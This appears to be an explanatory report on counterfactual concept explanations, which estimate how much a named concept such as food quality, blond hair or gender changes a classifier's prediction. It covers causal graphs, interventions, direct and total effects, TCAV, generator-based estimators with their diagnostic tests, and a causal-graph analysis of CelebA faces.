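# Counterfactual concept explanations: estimating how much a named concept changes a classifier's prediction

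## What it means for a concept to affect a prediction

A counterfactual concept explanation estimates how much a classifier's prediction would change if one concept in the input had a different value. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a restaurant review, and gives a score to each of several classes. A concept is a property of the input that people can name, such as the gender of a job applicant, the colour of a bird's plumage, or the food quality in a review, which can be good, bad or not mentioned. The classifier under study is called the explained model. If it gives a review a score of 0.9 for "positive", the explanation estimates what it would have predicted if the food had been bad.

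Studies of discrimination ask the same question. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) starts from a well-known experiment in which researchers submitted identical résumés for a lab manager's post under the name John or Jennifer. Faculty were significantly more likely to favour the male applicant. Because only the name differed, it caused the difference in their judgments. A concept explanation makes the same kind of comparison using a model's predictions instead of the faculty's judgments.

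Explanations of neural networks use concepts because the networks' raw inputs, such as pixels or fragments of words, mean little to the people who have to judge their decisions. But a concept can accompany a prediction without affecting it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" is active on every picture of a cardinal, while the prediction depends on the crest. Changing the color of the plumage would not change the score. An explanation that cited the plumage would be wrong about the model, no matter how strongly plumage and prediction were correlated in the data.

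### From concepts to input to prediction

The usual way to separate driving from accompanying is to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to what it affects. For restaurant reviews the graph is short:

circumstances of the visit → concepts (food, service, noise) → text of the review → prediction

When a guest reviews a restaurant and a classifier scores the review, concepts such as food and service quality can affect the prediction only through the text. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from the concepts to the text and another from the text to the prediction. The second arrow is the classifier itself, so anyone who can run it can find out exactly what it predicts for any text. The first arrow represents how people write about their experiences, for which there is no known formula.

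The graph ends in the prediction and leaves out the actual attribute being predicted. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this separation because the input always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute. For example, a review affects the model's prediction of whether a guest was satisfied, but it does not make the guest satisfied. How food affects guests is therefore a separate question from how it affects a model's scores, and an explanation of a bad model should accurately reflect that model's flaws.

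A structural causal model turns the graph into equations. Each variable gets one equation, which computes its value from its direct causes and from a noise term that stands for everything the graph leaves out. In the restaurant case:

service = h(management, noise)
text = g(food, service, noise)
prediction = f(text)

The noise in the second line covers who is writing, at what length, in what mood and with how many spelling mistakes.

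An intervention, written do(C = c), replaces the equation for the concept C with the constant c. The causes of C keep their values, and the remaining equations determine everything downstream of C. Observing that C equals c is different, because selecting reviews with good service also selects for whatever made the service good, which may have improved the food too. A common cause like this, which can make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other, is called a confounder.

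### The individual and the average effect

With these pieces in place, the effect of a concept on one prediction has a definition. Let x be an input in which the concept C has the value c, and let u be the circumstances that gave rise to it. The individual concept effect (ICaCE), which Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, introduced along with a collection of edited restaurant reviews, is

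ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

E is the average over the randomness that remains once the circumstances are fixed. If u determines every detail, including the wording, there is only one text x′ that the guest would have written, called the counterfactual input, and the effect is f(x′) − f(x). For a model with several classes, the effect is a list of numbers, one for each class.

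The average concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, had defined three years earlier for image classifiers, drops the reference to one input:

CaCE(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

The causal concept effect (CaCE) is an average treatment effect, like those measured in medical trials, with the concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome. Global explanations, which describe the model's general behaviour, aim to estimate the CaCE, while local explanations, which describe a single prediction, aim to estimate the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE).

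An invented example shows what do() does. A classifier scores 200 reviews on service alone, giving 0.9 if the service is good and 0.1 if it is bad.

| | Good service (score 0.9) | Bad service (score 0.1) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 80 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Bad food | 20 | 80 | 0.26 |

Changing the food in any of the 200 reviews while keeping the service the same does not change the score, so every individual effect is zero, and so is their average. But the mean score is (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.74 for reviews with good food and (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.26 for those with bad food. Comparing these means would suggest that food has an effect of 0.48, nearly half the scale. The means differ because well-managed restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, which makes management the confounder.

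The gap disappears when we compare only reviews with the same quality of service. Among the 100 reviews with good service, the 80 with good food and the 20 with bad food all score 0.9. Statisticians call this adjustment, and it works here because service is the only other thing that affects the score and it has been recorded. These conditions are harder to meet with real text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which score chatbot responses, and describes a dataset in which the negative texts also contain more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in mean reward between positive and negative texts then includes the effect of typos, and it can be large even if the reward model is insensitive to sentiment.

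The zero effect in the example also depends on the graph and cannot be worked out from the table alone. Suppose that management plays no part and that good kitchens attract good waiters, so that food affects service. Setting the food to good would then improve the service in many restaurants, and the average effect of food, with service allowed to change in response, would be the full 0.48. The 200 reviews would be the same in either case. More generally, Spirtes and Scheines state in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that, for linear relations, any observed correlation is compatible with an effect of any size if hidden common causes are possible. Every method for estimating concept effects therefore needs causal assumptions, whether or not its designers write them down.

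The average effect also depends on which reviews it covers. Suppose the classifier instead gives 0.9 only when food and service are both good, and 0.1 otherwise. With service held fixed, good food then raises the prediction by 0.8 in a review with good service and by nothing in a review with bad service. The average effect of food is 0.64 over the 100 reviews with good food, 0.16 over the 100 with bad food, and 0.40 over all 200. None of these is the right figure in general. Reber and colleagues separate the effect among inputs that have an attribute from the effect among those that lack it, note that the two can differ substantially, and say the choice depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

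### What changes, and what may change with it

Asking what would happen "had the food been different" requires specifying what the food would change to. Abraham and colleagues illustrate the options with a made-up review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has an overall rating of four stars out of five. Replacing the concept's value, so that the lobster is terrible, lowers the rating to two stars. Removing any mention of the lobster lowers it to three. For the waiter, both kinds of edit have the same effect, since making the waiter friendly or removing any mention of the waiter raises the rating to five. These are human ratings, but the same issue arises with a model's scores.

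Replacing a concept and removing it can reveal different mechanisms. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked three language models which of two men helping with a bake sale was incompetent, a low-income man who asks for help with the measurements or a rich man who checks the oven. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the text, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o frequently chose the man asking for help, so they had been avoiding that choice because the text included social information. When the researchers instead swapped the two men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. Removal alone would not have exposed this directional bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same answer in both cases.

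For questions from medical examinations, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, rather than changing their values, because it is hard to say whether changing a measure of heart function from 30 to 35 is meaningful. *OCCAM* (2026), a method for image classifiers, likewise removes a concept from the picture and records how the prediction changes. When a concept has several alternative values, an investigator may average over them, as Matton and colleagues do in their definition. They measure the distance between the model's answers before and after the change, which gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

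A concept's measured effect also depends on whether its mediators, the variables through which it acts, are allowed to change with it. Suppose a model that screens CVs uses only education, and gives a score of 0.8 to applicants with a degree and 0.3 to those without. Suppose also that gender influences education, so that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in the population hold degrees. If the gender on a CV is changed and education is held fixed, no applicant's score changes, so the direct effect of gender is zero. If education is allowed to change as well, the mean score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 when gender is set to male and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 when it is set to female. The total effect is 0.10, all of it through education. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a set of artificial CVs with this structure, where gender influences the hiring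 label only through variables such as education and work experience.

The standard definitions, which *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) sets out compactly, make the difference exact. Let X be the concept, with values 0 and 1, and M(x) the value that the mediator takes when X is set to x. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the concept is x and the mediator is m. Then:

total effect = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]
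natural direct effect = E[ Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]
natural indirect effect = E[ Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

In the CV example they come to 0.10, 0 and 0.10.

In a natural direct effect, the mediator stays at the level it would have had without the intervention. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, contrasts this with a controlled direct effect, for which the investigator fixes the mediator at a chosen level for everybody. The two effects can differ. Suppose a model favours men, but only among applicants with degrees. For a woman without a degree, the natural direct effect of gender is zero, because changing only her gender leaves her score the same. If the investigator first gives her a degree, changing her gender raises her score, so the controlled direct effect is not zero.

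Whether the direct or the total effect matters depends on the use. Pearl quotes a United States court for which the central question in a discrimination case was whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee's race, sex or age differed "and everything else had been the same", which is a question about the direct effect. Someone who wants to know whether a screening system carries inequality in education over into employment needs the total effect. The total effect also depends partly on the population the model is applied to. If the same CV model were used in a country where men and women hold degrees equally often, the total effect would drop to zero with no change to the model.

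The choice of effect determines what else may vary when a concept changes. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) always hold the confounders fixed, and hold the mediators fixed only when they want the direct effect. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues make a similar assumption, but point out that it fails when concepts exclude one another. For example, a street scene can't become a night scene and keep its midday sun.

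Estimating the effect for one person, including the consequences of changing the concept, takes more than percentages. Toker and colleagues use a three-step procedure that goes back to Pearl. Abduction infers the noise terms behind the actual case, action sets the concept to its new value, and prediction reruns the equations with the same noise. For a woman without a degree, whose score is 0.3, the result depends on the equations. If every woman with a degree would also have had one as a man, then one in three women without degrees would have gained one, and her expected effect is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. If the factors that decide a person's education as a man are unrelated to those that decide it as a woman, her chance of a degree as a man is 60 percent and the expected effect is 0.30. Both sets of equations reproduce the degree rates of 60 percent for men and 40 percent for women, and both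 give an average effect of 0.10. The percentages alone allow any effect from 0.17 to 0.50 for her. Bjøru and colleagues propose reporting such an interval when the equations are only partly known, which is more honest than giving a single figure that depends on an unstated guess.

### The search for the smallest change

Much of the literature on explainable AI uses "counterfactual explanation" in a different sense from this report, to mean a description of how an input would have had to differ for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people affected by automated decisions an explanation of what would have had to be different for a better result. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan and would have received it with an income of £45,000. Ideally, the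 explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision.

A concept effect is how much a classifier's score changes when a named concept in the input is edited. Suppose making the food bad in a restaurant review lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and the threshold for "positive" is 0.5. The concept effect is −0.2, even though the label stays the same. A search for the smallest edit that flips the label would pass over this one, and it might instead change several features at once, or a feature nobody asked about.

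The smallest change and the total concept effect also require different assumptions. Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies as a key difficulty because features, such as years of employment and pounds of income, sit on scales that do not map onto one another. Estimating a total concept effect requires knowledge of how the world's variables cause one another, which Wachter and colleagues do not need because they hold every variable constant except those they change. Bjøru and colleagues call the smallest-change kind "contrastive" and keep "counterfactual" for questions that do() expresses.

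### Why nobody can observe the effect

Only one version of each input exists. When a restaurant guest reviews a dinner, no dataset contains the review the same guest would have written after a worse one. Reber and colleagues use the statistical term for this, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Doctors face it too, since they cannot observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

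The explainer of a classifier is better off than the doctor in one respect. A treated patient cannot go back to being untreated, but a model can score any number of texts, and the same text twice. Given the counterfactual input, the effect is a subtraction. So, apart from any randomness in the model's own answers, all the uncertainty sits in that input, and estimating a concept effect mostly comes down to finding a good stand-in for a text or picture that never came into being. The estimate is then

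estimated ICaCE = f(stand-in) − f(x)

Gat and colleagues explain that the stand-in remains an approximation because producing the true counterfactual text would require the complete process that generated the original, including the value of every noise term, and nobody has this for real text. A human editor who rewrites the review is also guessing, though often plausibly. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the generating process themselves, so they know the value of every noise term, but their texts are artificial.

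### When the concept itself is vague

Even a perfect rewriter would need to know what to write, and a concept's name often doesn't specify this. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the problem with a hypothetical medical case. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one that promotes heart disease and one that prevents it. The risk of heart disease is 0.8 when a "medium" total combines a high level of the harmful kind with a low level of the protective kind, and 0.1 when the levels are reversed. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" therefore has no single effect. A randomised trial would still produce one number, and nothing in the trial would show that the number depended on the choice of drug.

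Epidemiologists have argued over the same problem with obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's view that the effect of lower body weight on mortality is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction may produce the same weight with different results. The article objects that this rule would also exclude high blood pressure, and even male sex, as causes, although epidemiologists have successfully treated such states as causes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends a more tolerant view, that a variable such as sex counts as a cause because other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can say how to manipulate it. On this view, gender may appear in the graph for a concept explanation, but the person editing the CV still has to decide whether to change only the first name or also the pronouns, the membership of a women's football club and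 the gap for maternity leave.

Reber and colleagues accept that this ambiguity is unavoidable. They observe that asking a language model to make a response "more helpful" defines a slightly different attribute from asking it to add relevant information. An estimate of a concept effect should therefore be reported with the wording of the edit, just as a drug trial's results are reported with the dose.

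The ambiguity is harmless when every way of making the change gives the same result. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines let heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so setting it to "medium" gives a risk of 0.3 either way. An investigator can test for this with a classifier by writing two versions of a review, one where the service is bad because the waiter is rude and one where it is bad because of an hour's wait, and running the model on both. If the scores differ, the investigator can report the range.

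## Measuring concept effects with generated images

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect (CaCE) and proposed a way to estimate it for image classifiers. They trained a second neural network to generate counterfactual images, then ran the classifier on them. They criticized many existing explanation methods for relying on correlations and ignoring confounding. Their main example was TCAV, which one of the four researchers, Been Kim, had helped create two years earlier.

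### What TCAV measures

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", scores a concept by the model's sensitivity along a direction in its internal space. As a picture passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, explain the method with stripes and zebras. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. For every zebra picture x they then calculate

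S(x) = rate at which the "zebra" score rises as the activations of x move in direction v

TCAV score = share of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV needs few examples. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that arms matter to a network's "dumbbell" class. But the TCAV score is only the fraction of pictures in which the sensitivity to a concept is positive, so it ignores how large the sensitivity is. If moving towards stripes raised the zebra score by one part in a thousand in every picture, the TCAV score would be 1.0, the same as if stripes alone determined the zebra score. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the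 size of the sensitivities instead.

Confounding comes from the example pictures, because the concept vector points towards whatever distinguishes them from other pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because chief executives wear suits. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement and point out that the TCAV score of one concept then includes the effect of another.

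In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then audited it on photographs in which they had inserted the artefact into more and more of the melanomas, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Two scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high but varied from one audit to the next. A model can react to an object it has never seen, so the true effect need not be exactly zero. But the classifier was the same in every audit, so the variation came from the audit photographs.

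### A generator with the concept as an input

To change a concept without changing its companions, Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). This is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder, that learn together to compress pictures and redraw them. For a picture of a red horizontal bar, training works as follows:

1. The encoder receives the picture and its labels, "red" and "horizontal". It outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, the latent code.
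2. The program draws one code, z, from this distribution.
3. The decoder receives z and the labels, and draws a picture.
4. The program adjusts both networks to increase the quantity below, and moves on to the next picture.

E[ log p(x | z, labels) ] − β · KL( q(z | x, labels) ‖ p(z) )

The first term increases as the redrawn picture gets closer to the original x. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* that the penalty limits how much information the code can carry, which pushes the decoder to take the colour from the label.

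After training, an investigator can keep z fixed, change the label from "red" to "green" and run the decoder again. Ideally, this produces the same bar in green. Encoding the image corresponds to abduction in Pearl's three-step procedure, since z stands for everything about the picture that the labels leave out. Monteiro and colleagues caution that z is not the real noise term, and that the decoder is not guaranteed to separate the effects of different labels.

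Goyal and colleagues built two estimators on this generator. The decoder-only estimator (Dec-CaCE) never looks at a real picture. It draws a code at random, decodes it once with the concept and once without, and averages the difference in the classifier's score over many such pairs:

Dec-CaCE = E[ f(D(z, C = 1)) − f(D(z, C = 0)) ], with z drawn from p(z)

Here D is the decoder and f the classifier. The single-image estimator (EncDec-CaCE) encodes a real picture x and redraws it with the concept flipped. For a picture that has the concept, the estimate is

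f(x) − f(D(z, C = 0)), with z obtained by encoding x

This estimates the individual effect, and its average over the test pictures estimates the CaCE. In one example, a classifier gives a photograph of a person in glasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman. It gives the redrawn photograph without glasses 0.40, so the glasses contribute 0.48. In this classifier's training data, 95 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men wore glasses. A classifier trained with a 60/40 split gave another photograph 0.94 with glasses and 0.92 without.

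The single-image calculation compares a real photograph with a generated one, so any blur or distortion the generator adds can affect the estimate. Both pictures in a decoder-only pair come from the same generator, so some of these flaws should cancel. One way to check the single-image version is to regenerate the photograph with its concept unchanged and see whether the classifier's score changes.

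### Coloured bars

Nobody can check such estimates on ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues started with images they generated. Each image shows a bar, which the classifier labels as horizontal or vertical. The concept is the bar's colour. The researchers can redraw any bar in another colour and measure the true effect directly. They made versions of the dataset that differed in how often each kind of bar was red, and trained a classifier on each version. The table gives the effect of red on the score for "horizontal".

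| Share of red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Decoder only | Single image | Difference of means | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.213 | 0.766 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 | 0.699 | 0.968 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.262 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Goyal and colleagues call the difference of means ConExp, for "conditional expectation". It is the CaCE formula without the do(), and it is misleading here, as it was with the restaurant reviews. With the 60/40 split, 60 percent of red bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignores colour would give red bars a mean score of 0.60 and the other bars a mean of 0.40. This difference of 0.20 accounts for nearly all of the 0.213 in the table.

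TCAV's scores need more care because they are on a different scale. A TCAV score is the fraction of images for which a small step towards the concept would raise the class score, so the neutral value is 0.5, and a score of 0.766 does not mean that colour moves the prediction by 0.766. Goyal and colleagues read the score of 1.000 in the 99/1 case as a claim that colour fully explains the decision, but the score only measures how often the influence is positive, not how large it is. Their criticism does hold for the 60/40 split, where changing the colour does nothing and TCAV still indicates a positive influence.

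The decoder-only estimates are within 0.05 of the true effect in every case. The single-image estimates are much too low when colour matters. They average 0.304 instead of 0.585 in the 99/1 case, and they are close to zero in the 99/50 case, where the true effect is 0.395.

### Bathrooms, showers and faces

For more realistic pictures, Goyal and colleagues used a method from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which pastes objects, such as a dog or a backpack, onto photographs of scenes. The scene is the class and the presence of the object is the concept. They used a single object and always pasted it at the same size in the same place. When they picked two scene classes at random, the classifier usually told them apart without relying on the object, so the object's effect was zero. They therefore chose the most easily confused pair, bathrooms and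 showers, to make the classifier more likely to use the object.

They ran this experiment in the original study and again in a revision. The revision used a generator whose latent code takes discrete values, a type that *Direct Optimization through arg max for Discrete Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018) had shown how to train. The revision also added CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. For CelebA, the classifier predicts whether a face is a man's or a woman's, and the concept in the table is blond hair.

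| Concept and split | Reference effect | Decoder only | Single image | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in bathroom / shower, original, 60/40 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.150 |
| Object, original, 99/1 | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.741 |
| Object, revision, 60/40 | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Object, revision, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Blond hair in women / men, 60/40 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
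| Blond hair, 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |

The difference of means overestimates the concept's effect in every row. TCAV scores are between 0.72 and 0.76 for the 60/40 splits and reach 1.0 for the 99/1 splits, whatever the concept. The decoder-only estimates are within 0.07 of the reference.

The single-image estimator is inconsistent. Its estimate of the pasted object's effect was close to the true effect in the original study but only half of it in the revision. The new generator may be responsible, although the revision also started from a different pretrained classifier. This estimator is the one that matters for explaining a single prediction, and its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the generator.

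For the faces, Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with a reference from StarGAN, another image generator, rather than with a true effect. StarGAN can change hair colour realistically, and they applied the single-image calculation to its pictures. Their own single-image estimates were within 0.01 of StarGAN's in all five splits they tried. The same estimator never came that close to a known true effect in the strongly biased settings, so the agreement is hard to take as proof of accuracy. If both generators had learned that blond hair goes with make-up, their estimates would agree but both be wrong.

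### Why a flipped label may do too little

A likely reason for the low single-image estimates is that the latent code of a red bar already contains its redness. *CEPAE* (2026), a study of counterfactuals for time series, explains that a conditional autoencoder trained only to reproduce its inputs can store everything in the code, including the effect of the label. The decoder can then reconstruct the input without using the label, so changing "red" to "green" leaves the bar partly red and barely changes the classifier's score.

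De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) found in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* that flipping a generator's label can have no effect on an encoded picture, even when the label does affect pictures generated from randomly drawn codes. This would explain why the random codes gave 0.592 for the coloured bars and the encoded pictures gave 0.304. A random code contains no particular bar's colour, so the decoder has to get the colour from the label.

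To remedy this, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues train additional networks to recognise each attribute in an image, then adjust the generator until these networks recognise the new value in its counterfactuals. For brain scans in which they had changed the patient's sex, recognition rose from about 0.82 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same networks were used to adjust the generator and to calculate this score, so part of the gain may come from fitting the images to those particular networks.

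A generator that follows a changed label more reliably can also preserve less of the original image. In an experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, the generator represented each face with 42 groups of latent variables. When they kept all 42 from the original photograph, changing the label "smiling" succeeded with a score of 0.85 out of 1. When they kept only 8 and resampled the rest, the score rose to 0.93, but the distance between a photograph and its regenerated version, with no label changed, grew from 3.7 to 20.9.

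### Why a flipped label may do too much

A generator learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, so it can learn the same correlations. Monteiro and colleagues measured this with coloured handwritten digits. In one version of the data, hue was unrelated to the digit, and in another, each digit had its own narrow range of hues. They trained three VAEs on each version and tried to use them to change the digit without changing the hue. The average error in hue, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 1.3 to 1.5 for the VAEs trained on unrelated hues and 10 to 14 for those trained on correlated hues. If a classifier relies partly on hue, the measured effect of the digit would therefore include some of the effect of hue, which is the confounding that CaCE is meant to remove.

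A few exceptions in the data can greatly reduce the error. When Monteiro and colleagues gave 1 percent of the digits a random hue and resampled the training pictures to make digit and hue independent, the error fell to between 2 and 3. Without the exceptions, resampling only reduced it to between 6 and 8, because some combinations of digit and hue never occurred. The 99/1 splits of Goyal and colleagues also contain exceptions. This may be one reason why their decoder-only estimates remained accurate, and it means that their results provide little evidence about concepts that always occur together.

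Real photographs contain many such correlations. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that correlated CelebA attributes stay entangled in its generator, so adding or removing one, such as a beard, tends to alter others. Newer generators do not always solve this. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) edits images with diffusion, the technique behind many current image generators, and presents it as an advantage that the edits respect correlations between features. This makes the images more plausible, but unsuitable for measuring the effect of blond hair alone.

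### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for real data, where the true effect is unknown. The positive test uses the class label itself as the concept, since it must affect the prediction. If changing a 3 into a 7 hardly changes the prediction of a good digit classifier, the generator is probably too weak. In the null test, the investigator gives each picture a dummy label by tossing a coin, and the estimated effect of this label should be close to zero.

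They ran both tests on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) had tied colours to digits. The class label had an average effect of 0.152, against an upper limit of about 0.2, and the dummy concept had an effect of 0.003. The limit makes sense if the effect is the size of the change averaged over ten classes, since a perfect classifier's score would fall by 1 for the old digit, rise by 1 for the new one and stay the same for the other eight.

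Goyal and colleagues state that failing a test suggests an estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can pass and still be wrong. The positive test is easy to pass because the class label is usually the most visible thing in an image. It also cannot detect a generator that changes too much. The VAEs that Monteiro and colleagues trained on correlated hues drew the requested digit correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time, but also changed its colour. If the classifier also relies on colour, this extra change increases the label's estimated effect and makes the test easier to pass.

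Another weakness of the null test is that it cannot show whether the generator confuses a concept with others that correlate with it. Epidemiologists use "negative controls", such as a drug that cannot cause the disease under study, to look for hidden bias. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that a control for detecting confounding must share the confounding of the variable of interest. The dummy label does not, because it is assigned by coin toss. Blond hair may correlate with make-up and gender in the training photographs, but the dummy label correlates with nothing. A generator that ignores all its labels would also pass the null test.

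A harder null test would use a mark that the classifier cannot detect but that correlates with the class in the generator's training data. For example, an investigator could label 90 percent of the women's photographs and 10 percent of the men's as having a mark too faint to affect the classifier. If adding the mark changed the classifier's score, the generator would be changing something else along with it. A result near zero would not prove that the generator changes only the mark, because opposing biases can cancel (see the separate article *Negative controls*).

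### What the method requires

The generator needs a label for every concept on every training picture. TCAV needs only a few dozen examples of a concept, but a conditional VAE has to learn what the concept looks like in combination with everything else. The generator also can't hold an unlabelled concept fixed, so that concept may confound the estimate. Goyal and colleagues assume that such hidden confounders have no significant influence, and acknowledge that data alone cannot confirm this.

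Each new kind of picture also needs a new generator. To train one for the bathrooms and showers, Goyal and colleagues had to add photographs from a larger collection. Adding a concept means labelling the pictures again and retraining the generator. Once the generator is trained, an estimate takes only two runs of the classifier per pair of pictures. Unlike TCAV, the method doesn't need access to the classifier's internal activations.

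Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, avoid the retraining by using existing generators, which may have learned from different data than the classifier. This saves most of the effort, but the pictures still depend on what the generator has learned. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes this as a problem for medical scans because, when a generated picture changes the diagnosis, it can be hard to tell how much of the change in the picture reflects the classifier and how much reflects the generator.

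## Local questions about face images answered with a causal graph

When an investigator flips a label in a generator like the one Goyal and colleagues trained, the training data determine what else changes in the picture. Bjøru and colleagues instead draw a causal graph of the concepts and calculate what else should change. In December 2025 they tried this on photographs from CelebA that a classifier labels "young". They ask how likely the label is to change to "old" if the person in the photograph had grey hair, wore glasses or were in fact old:

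P( new label = "old" | do(C = c′), photograph, original label = "young" )

Pearl calls this quantity the probability of sufficiency. It is the size of the individual effect, measured on the label instead of the score. If "young" counts as 1 and "old" as 0, a probability of 0.3 corresponds to an effect of −0.3. A change in the score that doesn't change the label counts as zero.

### From a photograph to a probability

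Bjøru and colleagues first choose their concepts from CelebA's 40 labelled attributes, keeping a few that correlate strongly with youth: gender, grey hair, glasses and makeup. Everything else in the image, such as the background, is left unnamed and should stay the same when these attributes change.

The researchers then built the causal graph, using a program to test which concepts depend on one another in the data and a language model to choose the direction of each arrow. In the graph, age and gender both affect grey hair, and age also affects glasses. They allowed no arrow between age and gender because they judged the correlation between the two in CelebA to be spurious.

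The graph does not specify how a particular person's hair responds to age. If age and gender each take two values, there are 16 possible rules for grey hair. Bjøru and colleagues excluded implausible ones, such as going grey only in youth, and fitted the shares of the rest to the data:

| When the person has grey hair | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never | 77.4% |
| Only if old and male | 15.1% |
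| Only if old | 7.1% |
| If old or male | 0.3% |
| Always | 0.1% |

The noise term for grey hair is the rule that applies to a person, and the photograph gives evidence about which rule that is. The rule "always" cannot apply to a young woman without grey hair, so the other four rules remain, with a combined share of 99.9 percent. Setting Young to 0 turns her hair grey under "only if old" and "if old or male", so the probability that it turns grey is (7.1 + 0.3) / 99.9, or about 7 percent. For a young man without grey hair, the probability is (15.1 + 7.1) / 99.6, or about 22 percent. Setting Young to 0 makes glasses more likely in the same way.

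Grey hair and glasses can each be present or absent, so there are four possible old versions of the person. In the last step, StarGAN, the generator that Goyal and colleagues used as a reference, draws each version once, with no random sampling. The classifier labels all four images, and the answer is the combined probability of the versions it labels "old".

### Three faces

Bjøru and colleagues examine three photographs, one of a man and two of women. For the man and the first woman, adding glasses does not change the label. Grey hair changes it for the man but not for the woman. Making either of them old changes the label with probability 1.

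Using the graph changes the answer for the second woman's photograph. The classifier still labels her "young" when StarGAN only ages her face, but "old" when it also adds grey hair, glasses or both. The probability that the label changes is therefore the probability that she would have at least one of the two, which is 0.121. By the shares in the table, grey hair accounts for about 0.074 of this, and glasses without grey hair for the rest. If the investigator ignores the arrows and changes only her age, the probability is 0, so all of the 0.121 total effect runs through the two mediators.

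Like other total effects, that number depends on the population. More than three quarters of the people in the model never go grey, which is unusual outside a collection of celebrity photographs. If half of all women had grey hair when old, the same classifier and photograph would give a probability of about 0.5 or more.

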